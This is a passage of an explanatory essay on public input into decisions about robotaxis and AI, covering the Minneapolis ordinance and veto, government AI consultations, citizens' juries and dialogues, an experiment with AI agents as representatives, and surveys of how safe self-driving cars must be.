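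The ordinance passed its committee on 29 September by seven votes to four, with two members absent. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reported that supporters might struggle to get the nine votes needed to override a veto. The full council approved the ordinance on 1 October, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, saying that it made no sense to require a driver in a driverless car and that Minneapolis was open to innovative technology, according to KYMA's *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules* (2026). On 15 October, the council voted 7–5 to override the veto, two votes short of the nine needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

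Frey's spokesperson had also called the ordinance "a back door ban" and warned that it would tempt the state to pre-empt the city, as MPR News reported. "Ban" is fair in the sense that a city requiring a licensed driver in every car would have no robotaxis, and Waymo would lose much of its reason to come. Supporters could reply that Waymo was already testing in Minneapolis with people behind the wheel, and that a city without good safety data might sensibly want to keep them there for a while. But if the purpose was safety, the rule needed a way for companies to earn an exemption. A human monitor also doesn't guarantee much, since the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had one. If the purpose was jobs, as the sponsors also openly said, the city was asking passengers to pay for a driver the car might not need.

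Salisbury's complaint was about drivers who refuse passengers. A monitor who could not refuse a ride might have preserved most of the benefit to blind residents, if a company was willing to run the service on those terms. It seems easy to imagine a compromise that required monitors for a fixed period and banned cancelling, but neither the ordinance nor the veto was such a compromise.

The fear of pre-emption came from experience. In March 2024 Frey vetoed an ordinance that raised pay for Uber and Lyft drivers. That time the council overrode the veto, as MPR News (2024) reported, and Frey complained that it should have consulted the companies and their customers while drafting the ordinance. Two months later the state legislature pre-empted the ordinance with its own pay law, which set lower rates than the city's. The council's vote still helped win a minimum rate for drivers across Minnesota.

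Frey has called for "thoughtful regulation for safety" and wants the state to take the lead. Wonsley and the other sponsors said after the failed override that they would try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). That same week, the council of neighbouring St. Paul moved more slowly, telling its planning commission to study the cars and suggest safeguards on safety, data-sharing and worker protections. Waymo was still testing in Minneapolis with people at the wheel and had not yet taken a paying customer there.

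### Boston and Cambridge

In Massachusetts, the same conflict has taken place at both city and state level. Boston councillors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would have made companies wait for a study of the effects and then keep a human safety operator in each car. *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that unions rallied in Cambridge in October 2026, and that several groups warned a Transportation Committee there of economic and safety risks. The unions' clearest success came at state level, when the governor's office dropped its permit provision. Because Waymo wanted the state to change the law, its opponents only had to prevent a change. In San Francisco in 2023, by contrast, a permit system was already running, and the commission would have needed a reason to refuse.

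### Written consultations on AI

National governments have also invited the public to comment on AI policy. Aaronson and Moreno compared three of these consultations to see what became of the comments. They listed all the respondents and sorted them by how they described themselves. They then asked how and when each government had approached the public, what background material it supplied, whether it tried to reach a broad range of people, who replied, and whether it showed that it had used the replies.

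| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | A national roadmap for ethical AI |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of published submissions | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% |
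| What the government showed | A report linking some comments to planned measures | An official's remark that the agency had "listened to concerns" | A statement that comments had improved the roadmap |

Australia received about 19 submissions per million residents, while Colombia and the United States each received about one. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before comments opened and did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent said it was hard to find. Only one of the 73 responses was classed as coming from an individual. The American agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. A high share of its respondents were individuals, but someone who responds as an individual may still be a software developer whose work depends on the answer, and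 Aaronson and Moreno describe the respondents as insiders with a stake in the dispute over open models. About a third of the individuals were anonymous, and this group strongly favoured open models.

Australia made the most effort to consult the public. As well as taking written submissions, it held a virtual town hall for 345 people and eleven roundtables, though it published no details of who attended. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the Robodebt scandal may have helped. A royal commission was reporting at the time on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded repayments from people on welfare. People may be more willing to comment on automated decisions soon after seeing some go badly wrong.

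Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. Aaronson and Moreno found that it kept the draft's structure and content and did not highlight any changes the comments had produced, although the ministry told them that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones. The NTIA's report mentioned that it had sought comments but did not show how they had influenced it. Australia's interim response did link particular concerns to particular measures, including a temporary expert group that worked until September 2024 to help design safeguards.

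Aaronson and Moreno still judge that none of the three governments was "responsive", a level they added to the participation spectrum between "consult" and "involve". This seems too harsh for Australia, since they also report that the comments influenced the creation of the expert group, though that is a small result for 510 submissions. Their method can detect only influence that a government records, so it would miss a paragraph that an official changed because of a comment without saying so. On the other hand, they chose these countries partly because all three published the comments they received. Governments that do not publish comments may well do worse.

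Aaronson and Moreno's recommendations include advertising consultations more widely, holding regular online town halls and showing people how officials responded. The last matters most, because advertising a consultation only wastes more people's time if officials ignore the comments. Many people already expect to be ignored. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that, on average across its member countries, 32% of people think a government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

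### Who is heard, and what officials may weigh

Hearings favour people who know in advance what they stand to gain or lose. A rideshare driver can see the threat to next year's income, and a blind resident knows how many rides have fallen through. If robotaxis turn out safer than human drivers, the pedestrians they spare will never know they were spared, and the pedestrians a bad system would hit can't know that beforehand, so neither group will testify. Bystanders are therefore the least likely to attend, although they have the strongest complaint about not having been asked. A council can partly make up for this by getting independent evidence on injuries before the hearing.

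Good testimony can also reach an official who has no power to act on it. An elected council may consider almost anything within its authority that voters care about, including jobs. A licensing agency has to apply the criteria in its statute and rules, and a court may overturn a refusal based on anything else. Protecting drivers' incomes was not among the California commission's goals for robotaxis, so a taxi driver's testimony there about lost fares probably could not affect the decision, while the same testimony in Minneapolis addressed the ordinance's central concern. Blocked fire engines were more clearly a matter for California's DMV, which can suspend a company's permits but does not hold a public hearing on each application. Written comments have a similar problem. An American agency making a binding rule must normally respond to significant comments, and people can sue if it doesn't.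 The NTIA was writing a report for the White House, so nobody could force it to respond.

It is hard to show that testimony altered any of these decisions. San Francisco's objections may have helped to delay the 2023 vote, but the companies got what they had asked for. The Minneapolis ordinance had seven supporters in committee a week after the hearing and seven at the override two weeks later, so the public argument in between produced no net gain. The hearing may have strengthened resolve on both sides. Frey's veto suited the residents who wanted robotaxis, but the reasons he gave were the logic of the rule and the risk of pre-emption. The Massachusetts drivers did change an outcome, but through a meeting with a state official, not a public hearing. They said much the same about lost work as the Minneapolis drivers, but their governor could drop the provision without anyone else's vote.

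## Citizens' juries, public dialogues and AI representatives

The organisers of a citizens' jury choose residents by lot, rather than hearing from whoever turns up, as at a public hearing. They pay the jurors and give them several days to study a question they may never have thought about. This way, a pedestrian who would never spend an evening at city hall can have a say. newDemocracy's *UNDEF Handbook* (2018) explains that, unlike a criminal jury, which only announces a verdict, a citizens' jury also gives officials the reasoning and evidence behind its recommendations.

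### How a citizens' jury works

Citizens' juries usually have 12 to 24 members and last two to seven days, according to *Democratising decisions about technology*, a toolkit from the RSA, a British charity that ran a jury on AI. The process has six steps, and something can go wrong at each.

1. The sponsor sets a question, which should be clear and still open. A sponsor that has already decided to admit robotaxis may ask only where they should pick people up, and no later safeguard will bring back the bigger question.
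2. The organisers choose jurors by lot, usually adjusting the group to match the population on age, sex, ethnicity and income. People can decline, so those who accept may be unusually interested in the subject. Small minorities can also vanish. If 2% of residents are blind, a jury of 25 people picked purely at random has about a 60% chance of including no blind person.
3. Expert witnesses present evidence from different sides, and jurors question them. Whoever picks the witnesses can tilt the result, so an independent advisory group should oversee the choice.
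4. Neutral facilitators run the discussion. Confident jurors may dominate anyway, and a facilitator who works for the sponsor may steer people towards a convenient consensus.
5. The jurors agree on recommendations and explain them. If the organisers write the report, they can soften a demand or leave out a dissenting view.
6. The authority replies in public and gives reasons for whatever it rejects. Usually nothing forces it to.

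Recruitment can fall short for practical reasons. The British Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that researchers struggled to recruit enough non-drivers from the villages around Norwich to discuss self-driving cars in the city, partly because of the journey. The evidence presented to jurors can also mislead them unintentionally. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, worked with health researchers on juries about whether people should get an explanation when a computer makes a decision about them. The ICO later acknowledged that stressing the accuracy of AI systems without explaining their limitations may have led jurors to trust the decisions and undervalue explanations.

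### The RSA's jury on automated decisions

In 2018 the RSA asked a jury, "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" The words "if any" allowed the jurors to reject the systems altogether. Automated decision systems are computer systems that make or inform decisions about people, such as whom to interview for a job or whom the police should stop. Many only advise an official, so they are less independent than a robotaxi, but the people they affect rarely chose them either.

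Between 25 and 29 people from England and Wales took part over four days between May and October, and heard 24 expert witnesses. A market research company recruited the jurors, aiming for roughly equal numbers who felt positive, negative and neutral about technology. Jurors who attended every session received £355 plus expenses. The RSA also held two separate workshops with young men from ethnic minorities, because it expected that their experiences would get little attention in a jury that mirrored the whole population.

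The jurors' demands depended heavily on who would use the system. They broadly supported AI in the National Health Service, which they trusted, though they worried that patients' data might be used in insurance decisions. They trusted the police much less, and for police use they wanted human oversight and a way to hold someone accountable. For recruitment, according to a separate RSA summary, they wanted an outside auditor to set and enforce guidelines. They were open to a computer deciding their own pay rises if they knew about it and could see the criteria. Their general conditions included unbiased training data, independent audits, and a legal right to an explanation and an appeal.

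In a survey of 2,074 British adults that April, 60% had opposed using such systems in recruitment and criminal justice. The jurors mostly set conditions instead of asking for a ban. This difference doesn't show that deliberation made people more favourable, because the jury's question invited conditions and the jury was a different and far smaller group.

The RSA's process was weakest at the end. Jurors had approved a summary of each session, but RSA staff wrote the final report. The charity also had no power to carry out the recommendations, so it planned an event where jurors could hear reactions from people who might. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, paid for the jury. The RSA designed it independently, but a company that sells AI benefits if the public comes to accept it.

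The RSA also had mixed motives. Balaram's *The ethics of ceding more power to machines* argued that decisions about technology should be made with the public, but warned that people who feel excluded may resist innovation and lose its benefits. The RSA's summary suggested that public engagement could significantly "improve" the survey's figures, including the 60% opposed, but lower opposition is an improvement only if the opponents were wrong.

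### Britain's dialogues on self-driving vehicles

A public dialogue resembles a jury, but it usually involves more people and ends with an account of their views instead of a collective answer. The British government has commissioned several about self-driving vehicles. Kantar Public's *Future roads public dialogue* (2018) describes one of the earliest, which brought 99 people together for two and a half days to discuss four road technologies, including automated vehicles and platooning (vehicles travelling in close convoy).

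A larger dialogue followed between October and December 2018, with over 150 people at 15 workshops in Abergavenny, Glasgow, Leeds, Millbrook and Milton Keynes. Each person attended an evening session, a full-day session and a half-day session. *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019) explains that the organisers wanted to know what shapes people's views of connected and automated vehicles, and how and why those views change. In three of the places, some participants tried a simulator, a self-driving pod or a highly automated car. Riding in a pod at only ten miles an hour convinced some of them that driverless roads were further off than they had thought.

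Most participants were positive overall, but they set conditions. They wanted the vehicles to be safe for people inside and outside them, and the service to be affordable and reach rural areas. They also wanted to know who would be responsible when something went wrong. Some feared that companies would design for the biggest markets and neglect disabled people, who had the most to gain. Participants were reluctant to share vehicles with strangers unless it cut the cost of a journey by at least 25 to 50%. One asked, "What if someone doesn't want a driverless car?" According to Stilgoe, who helped run the dialogue, participants also demanded that the government oversee developers and make them share information.

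The dialogue had little room for that question. Many participants thought automation would come whatever the public felt, but believed they should be able to influence how it came. The original plan included a question about the government's role in developing and deploying the vehicles, but the organisers gave it a lower priority to make time to discuss shared ownership and shared rides. They still recorded comments on the government's role when participants raised it.

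An independent evaluation, the Department for Transport's *CAV Public Acceptability Dialogue* (2019), examined how the findings were used. They influenced the wording and communication of the strategy of the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, but were unlikely to change its goals in substance. The centre also used them to argue for keeping safety and security central to its budget plans. The findings corrected some assumptions, such as the belief that older people would find the technology harder to trust than younger people would. Some officials and outside experts said they had learned little new. The evaluators thought the dialogue would have achieved more if policymakers had helped to choose the questions from the start, since the centre that would use the answers was not directly running the project.

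Stilgoe and Cohen, who contributed to the 2018 dialogue, wrote "Rejecting acceptance" partly in response to this kind of experience. They object that engagement aimed at acceptance treats people as users and wrongly presumes that the technology is already well defined. If the vehicles are still being defined, people can help decide what they should be for, as well as whether to ride in them. The head of the government's centre came close to aiming for acceptance in a foreword to McCool's report, which said that only building public trust would secure the full benefits. Stilgoe and Cohen conclude from two large dialogues that such exercises can change established ideas about the technology and the public, but only if policymakers are open to this.

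A defender of acceptance could reply that if the cars save lives, helping people to accept them saves lives too. That is fair when the evidence is good and the organisers present all of it. But if they count acceptance as success, a dialogue that exposes a real danger is a failure. Stilgoe and Cohen would rather judge whether a government stays "in dialogue" over time than judge each exercise separately. This makes sense for a technology that keeps changing, though a government could stay in dialogue for years without having to answer a particular objection.

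Later exercises have been narrower. In 2024 the University of Leeds ran eight workshops on a future in which every vehicle drives itself. They found that people's priorities differed from those of policymakers and developers, according to UKERC's *Public Views on Connected Autonomous Vehicles*. The research that included the Norwich workshops involved 84 people, with separate groups for drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. The Department for Transport wanted to know how participants understood "careful and competent" driving, the standard in the Automated Vehicles Act, and how a car should be shown to meet it. Participants said that the government should set the benchmark, an independent body should check it, and checks should continue after the cars were in service. They said they distrusted information straight from manufacturers.

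These workshops took place before the department consulted on its draft safety principles, which was better timing than in 2018. But Parliament had already put "careful and competent" into law. Some participants thought the phrase was too vague, and one called it "the best we have out of a bad bunch". By then, participants could affect only how officials explained the phrase.

### Juries and assemblies since 2025

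More recently, organisers have held or proposed several panels on AI. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met in an assembly run by two universities, which have no power to pass laws. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports the assembly's 20 proposals and the results of a survey of 734 people.

An Irish parliamentary committee on AI recommended a citizens' assembly as one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. Its second report, in June 2026, repeated the recommendation, and the committee's vice-chair was still urging the government to set one up, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving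 public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent British assembly. As far as the published accounts show, none of this has yet changed a decision to deploy a system.

The ICO's juries, held in February and March 2019, had a clearer effect. Jurors and policymakers discussed the findings in May, and the results fed into national guidance on explaining AI decisions, according to HeRC, a health research centre. Jurors had cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice than in medicine, and the guidance told organisations to take the context into account. The ICO was already writing the guidance and had a question it wanted answered, which probably mattered more than the jury's design. The juries still only informed advice on how to use such systems, not a decision about whether to use them.

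### AI agents as representatives

A jury takes a few dozen people several days, and AI companies make far more decisions than juries could consider. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested a possible substitute in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An AI agent interviewed each person and then argued on that person's behalf in a written discussion with other agents. Another AI program, the "Policy Writer", drafted the group's policy and revised it during the discussion.

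The task was to divide a budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. The researchers recruited Americans online and analysed the answers of 746 people, after excluding 68 who had failed an attention check. Every participant tried three processes in random order:

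- In direct discussion, the person joined a written debate with four AI agents that played other members of the public.
- With an AI representative, an agent interviewed the person and then took their place in the debate.
- With a single AI, the Policy Writer interviewed the person, added four mock interviews with invented people and wrote the policy without any debate.

Direct discussion came out best, with an average satisfaction of 7.6 out of 10, against 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single AI. To see how nearly a representative replaced taking part, the researchers worked out how much of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion it closed:

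share recovered = (representative − single AI) ÷ (direct discussion − single AI)

Anthis and colleagues report 68% for satisfaction and 82% for fairness. The same division gives lower figures for their two other satisfaction measures. The scores in the table are in standard deviations, which makes different scales comparable.

| Measure | Representative above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share recovered |
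|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The remaining difference in perceived fairness between a representative and direct discussion was small enough to be chance. All these figures measure how people felt about the process, and a process people like could still produce a bad policy. "Direct discussion" also meant one person in a group of machines. When asked to compare a representative with a discussion among humans, which nobody in the study had tried, participants split evenly. People did prefer to speak for themselves, but the study doesn't show how an AI representative compares with a citizens' jury.

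Juries are valuable partly because jurors can change their minds after hearing a witness or a neighbour, and their recommendations reflect this. An AI representative argues from an interview given before the debate, and the person it represents isn't there to reconsider. Anthis and colleagues hope that agents could discuss confidential information that companies and governments cannot show to the public. The people represented could not then check what had persuaded their agents, and would have to trust whoever ran the system. In this experiment, Google's model powered the representatives, and Google has an obvious interest in the subject they debated, AI policy.

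The researchers had first run simulations in which agents represented invented people. In 1,000 of these, the agents wrote open-ended policies for governing swarms of AI agents, and they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. Dividing a fixed budget forced them to disagree. The researchers then ran 5,947 budget discussions and measured each person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted:

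similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences across the four priorities

Suppose someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Asking for specific percentages also helped, and helped more if the agent did not exaggerate them. Agents did better if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Mistral Large did worst of the five models. Telling an agent to rely more on logic and less on personal stories made no significant difference.

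In human meetings, people of higher status often talk more. The experiment removed that advantage by giving the agents aliases and one message per round, but it introduced others. People who know how to instruct an agent or can afford a better model could gain influence, whether or not they have more at stake. If everybody learned the same techniques, the advantages might partly cancel out, but debates would be long and stubborn. Participants with less cooperative agents also favoured representation more, relative to direct discussion, so a company that wanted satisfied users would have a reason to make its agents stubborn. Organisers could cap the length of messages, use one model for everyone and rotate the speaking order, which is easier than limiting how much a human juror talks. Anthis and colleagues suggest budgets for speaking, but say that their effects still need testing. They recommend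 using agents to amplify human input, not replace it, and 80% of their participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

### When a panel binds anyone

Critics suspect that many of these exercises exist to make decisions look legitimate after they have been made. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this "participation-washing". It describes cities that require workshops before approving a building project, but where the experts who run them may ignore what people say. The paper also counts as participation the unpaid work that people do for AI systems, often without knowing it, such as labelling photographs online to prove they are human. By that standard, a cyclist whose movements help to train a robotaxi is already participating, without consent or pay.

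Their paper argues from examples, so it doesn't show how often panels are a sham. The charge partly fits the 2018 dialogue, which changed the government's language more than its goals, though the organisers published the criticisms along with the praise. Sloane and colleagues also point out that consultation is tied to a particular place, while technology companies want products that spread everywhere at little extra cost. A robotaxi company might consult residents of one sunny city and cite the results in Minneapolis, where the roads are icy and different people are at risk. The researchers want longer partnerships with the communities affected, but doubt that companies that profit from extracting people's data can sustain them.

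Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia (2023), in *What do the public think about AI?*, reviewed evidence that included nine deliberative exercises. They warn that box-ticking undermines the legitimacy of a decision, and say that meaningful participation requires a commitment from the people who will decide. That commitment means little unless it comes before the panel meets, from a body with the power to act, and on a question where "no" is still a possible answer. Since 2019, the law in the German-speaking region of Belgium has required the region's parliament to debate the recommendations of its citizens' assemblies and give reasons for rejecting any. A personal promise is weaker than a legal duty. President Emmanuel Macron of France said he would pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but he then rejected some, and his government weakened others.

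Even the Belgian law only requires politicians to answer. Laws probably shouldn't require more than that, because nobody elected the jurors and voters cannot remove them. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens to prepare for its 2018 referendum on abortion, but the voters made the decision. For robotaxis, a city or state could refuse to issue a permit until the licensing authority had replied to a jury's report, which would give the jury some leverage without a veto. The authority would still have to follow its statute, so a jury with wider concerns, such as drivers' incomes, would have to meet before legislators write the permit criteria.

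## How safe an autonomous system must be

Anyone who writes permit criteria for robotaxis has to say how safe the cars must be. Since no car is perfectly safe, this means deciding how much harm is acceptable. Researchers have studied both the risks people already live with and the risks they say they would accept, and for cars the two approaches give very different answers.

### What people put up with and what they say

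In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, proposed working out acceptable risk from people's behaviour, a method known as revealed preference. Starr assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a nearly ideal balance between the risks and benefits of the technologies it used. A new technology would then be acceptable if it was no more dangerous than existing ones with similar benefits. To judge nuclear power, Starr counted the deaths connected with conventional power stations, about four a year for each million kilowatts of capacity, and used that rate as the limit. Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"* explains that Starr also distinguished voluntary risks, such as rock climbing, from involuntary ones. Starr estimated that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times as great as involuntary ones.

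By this method, self-driving cars would be acceptable if they killed no more people than human drivers do, since the cars offer at least the same benefits. The weak point is Starr's assumption that people who tolerate a risk find it acceptable. Pedestrians put up with traffic partly because they have nowhere else to walk.

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tried asking people directly in 1978, a method that researchers call expressed preference. They gave members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies. For each one, people judged whether the current risk of death was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. Half of all the answers were that it should be safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the exercise with 75 Americans in 2013, and this share fell to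 26%. Cars still failed. People who had begun by rating the risks of the 30 items wanted cars to be 7.9 times safer, and people who had begun with the benefits wanted them to be 4.7 times safer. (With 33 people in one group and 42 in the other, the difference may be chance.)

Some of the other answers are hard to take at face value. Respondents thought skiing would have to be 7 to 12 times safer, but that handguns, which they rated the riskiest item on the list, were already about safe enough. Legislators shouldn't copy these numbers into law, but the study also gives some idea of what bothers people about a risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that dread influenced people's sense of risk more than it had in 1978, and that it was now more closely associated with a lack of choice and control. Both apply to driverless cars, since passengers don't control the driving and nearby pedestrians haven't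 chosen to be exposed to it.

### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, applied the direct approach to driverless cars. Interviewers approached people in parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and the researchers analysed answers from 549 people in South Korea and 499 in China. The method had four steps:

1. The researchers randomly assigned each person to consider either human-driven or self-driving cars. They told the second group that self-driving cars would do the daily transport of the future.
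2. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".
3. For each type of car, the researchers plotted the share of people who found a risk easy or fully acceptable against the size of the risk, and fitted a curve.
4. They read the curves backwards to find the risk that a given share of people would accept, and divided the figure for human driving by the figure for self-driving.

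Liu and colleagues inferred how much safer people want self-driving cars to be by comparing the risks they accepted from human driving and from self-driving, so respondents could not simply pick a round number. Averaged over acceptance rates from 30% to 80%, the accepted risk of death was 5.5 times as high for human driving as for self-driving in South Korea, and 4.7 times as high in China. The ratios were lower for injuries (4.0 and 2.4) and property damage (3.5 in both countries). The researchers conclude that people implicitly want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, or to cause 75% to 80% fewer deaths.

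The Korean figures also show how far these answers are from everyday life. The last column applies each rate to 51 million people, roughly South Korea's population.

| | Deaths per 100,000 people a year | Deaths a year in a country of 51 million |
|---|---|---|
| Actual toll | 8.5 | About 4,300 |
| Half of respondents accept from human driving | 1.0 | About 510 |
| Half of respondents accept from self-driving | 0.22 | About 110 |

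The ratio of 1.0 to 0.22 is 4.5, in line with the general finding. But the actual toll was 8.5 times what half of the respondents said they would accept from human drivers, and 39 times what they would accept from self-driving cars. In China, the actual toll was about 90 times the accepted figure for human driving and 376 times the figure for self-driving. If governments took these answers literally, they would have to close the roads to human drivers, which hardly anybody in either country is asking for.

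Liu and colleagues explain that people have to tolerate more risk than they consider acceptable to use vehicles, and acknowledge that people find very small numbers hard to judge. The absolute limits are therefore a bad guide to what the public will tolerate, but the ratio between them is a better one because both groups probably understated their tolerance. If Koreans would in practice tolerate 8.5 times as much risk as they say from either kind of car, they would tolerate about 1.9 deaths per 100,000 people a year from self-driving cars. That is over 900 deaths a year, less than a quarter of the actual toll. But people have had a century to get used to human drivers and may be less forgiving of a machine, so this estimate may be too high.

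Two further experiments examined the reason for the ratio. In them, 292 students in China and 273 in South Korea imagined a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each with the average safety record of all human drivers. They rated the risk of the self-driving ride as less acceptable, at 4.7 against 5.4 out of 10 in China and 4.0 against 4.6 in South Korea. They also felt more fear in the self-driving car and trusted its driving less. In the statistical analysis, the lower trust explained the lower acceptance, but fear did not. Fear did help explain why the Korean students were less willing to take the self-driving ride.

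The students may not have fully believed that the self-driving car was as safe as the researchers said. If so, part of the extra safety they demanded was a margin against false claims, and that part should shrink as the evidence improves. In a final experiment, the researchers told 120 Korean students that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, and these students accepted its risk as readily as others had accepted a human driver's. The researchers did not test a taxi that was two or three times as safe, so a smaller margin might have been enough.

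### Drivers who rate themselves highly

American surveys found similarly high demands for safety and a possible cause. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) questioned 4,566 people in three preregistered studies, publishing their predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data. In the first, 1,745 people said how much safer than the average human driver a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half considered a self-driving car and half a human driver with a known safety record. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average human driver. At 75% or 90% fewer accidents, people were significantly more willing to ride with a human driver than in an equally safe self-driving car.

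The same people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and people who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car. The 66% doesn't by itself prove that people overrated their driving, because a few reckless drivers can cause a large share of crashes. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one crash per million miles, while reckless drivers cover the other 10% and have eleven. The average is two crashes per million miles, so half of all crashes would disappear if everyone drove like the careful majority. The second study avoided this problem by asking 896 people how their safety ranked among American drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them, and since only half of drivers can be in the safer half, many respondents must have been wrong.

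If people demand so much of self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving, correcting that opinion should lower their demands. In May 2018, two months after the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 online workers that most people overrate themselves, and gave driving as one example. Those who read this warning placed themselves around the 61st percentile for safety, compared with the 73rd for those who did not. They also demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not fall significantly, as the researchers had predicted they would. People's opinion of their own driving may therefore be correlated with what they demand of self-driving cars without being the main cause of it.

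Shariff and colleagues asked people about riding in self-driving cars. A driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi can reasonably compare it with their own driving, but for a pedestrian the alternative is a stranger at the wheel. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reviews research in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. It also cites American evidence from 2024 that people want less automation for themselves than for others because they overrate their own driving. The death tolls in the Korean and Chinese survey covered everyone on the road, so that survey is a better guide to what citizens want, while the American studies are more useful for judging demand for the cars.

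All these surveys predate ordinary robotaxi service in large American cities, and later researchers have tended to ask other questions. Rafe and Das analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2024 to see whether worry about dangerous local drivers made people rate AI more highly as a driver. Worry had a small direct effect in that direction, but worried people were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their ratings and nearly cancelled it out. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) reports the views of people who had ridden in the cars. Some felt safer because the car obeyed the law and drove cautiously, and one recalled late-night arguments with tired or irritable taxi drivers. Another distrusted cars designed by programmers "who may not even hold a driver's license". These passengers were judging the car's behaviour and its makers. We can't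 assume that passengers, or people who have shared a street with robotaxis for years, would still ask for a factor of four or five.

### Which human driver?

People's stated preferences do not determine how much safety they can reasonably demand. The most common proposed standard is a positive risk balance, which requires the system to cause less harm overall than the people it replaces. Applying it requires a human benchmark, the rate at which people cause harm when doing the same task under comparable conditions. For driving, the benchmark is usually the average driver.

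The average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. In the invented example above, a robotaxi that was 10% safer than average would have 1.8 crashes per million miles, nearly twice as many as the careful drivers who cover most of the distance. Pedestrians would be worse off every time it replaced one of those drivers. A car four to five times as safe as average would have 0.4 to 0.5 crashes per million miles, about half as many as the careful drivers. Real crash rates will differ, but this seemingly extreme demand may require only a moderate improvement on a sober, attentive driver.

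Several governments have chosen a stricter benchmark, at least in words. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) compares the European rules. The table adds the American federal safety regulator's approach, as described in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024).

| Rules | How safe the vehicle must be |
|---|---|
| United Nations and European Union | No more overall risk than a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle |
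| Great Britain | At least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" |
| Germany | In one place, no significant danger beyond what is typical of local traffic; in another, safer than human-driven vehicles; elsewhere, no danger to life and limb at all |
| United States | No "unreasonable risk", which the regulator mostly judges by vehicle standards and by defects that it can link to a pattern of harm |

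Nolte and colleagues point out that the German rules contradict themselves. A car can't be merely as safe as local traffic and also endanger nobody. If officials enforced the strictest wording, no self-driving car could operate. Nolte and colleagues think the British Act is the most consistent, partly because it allows for some remaining risk.

For people outside the car, "careful and competent" is a better standard than the average, because the average includes drunk drivers and pedestrians should not have to accept a standard lowered by them. British courts already use it to decide whether someone is guilty of careless driving, by asking whether they drove worse than a competent and careful driver would have. But courts judge one incident at a time, and nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers as a group, so a company cannot look up the rate it has to match. A regulator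 could estimate that rate by leaving out crashes that involved drink, speeding or distraction, or it could do what the courts do and ask how a good driver would have handled a particular situation. The UN rules use a version of the second approach, requiring the car to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The average driver is much easier to measure, which may be why companies like the comparison.

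### When a better average is not enough

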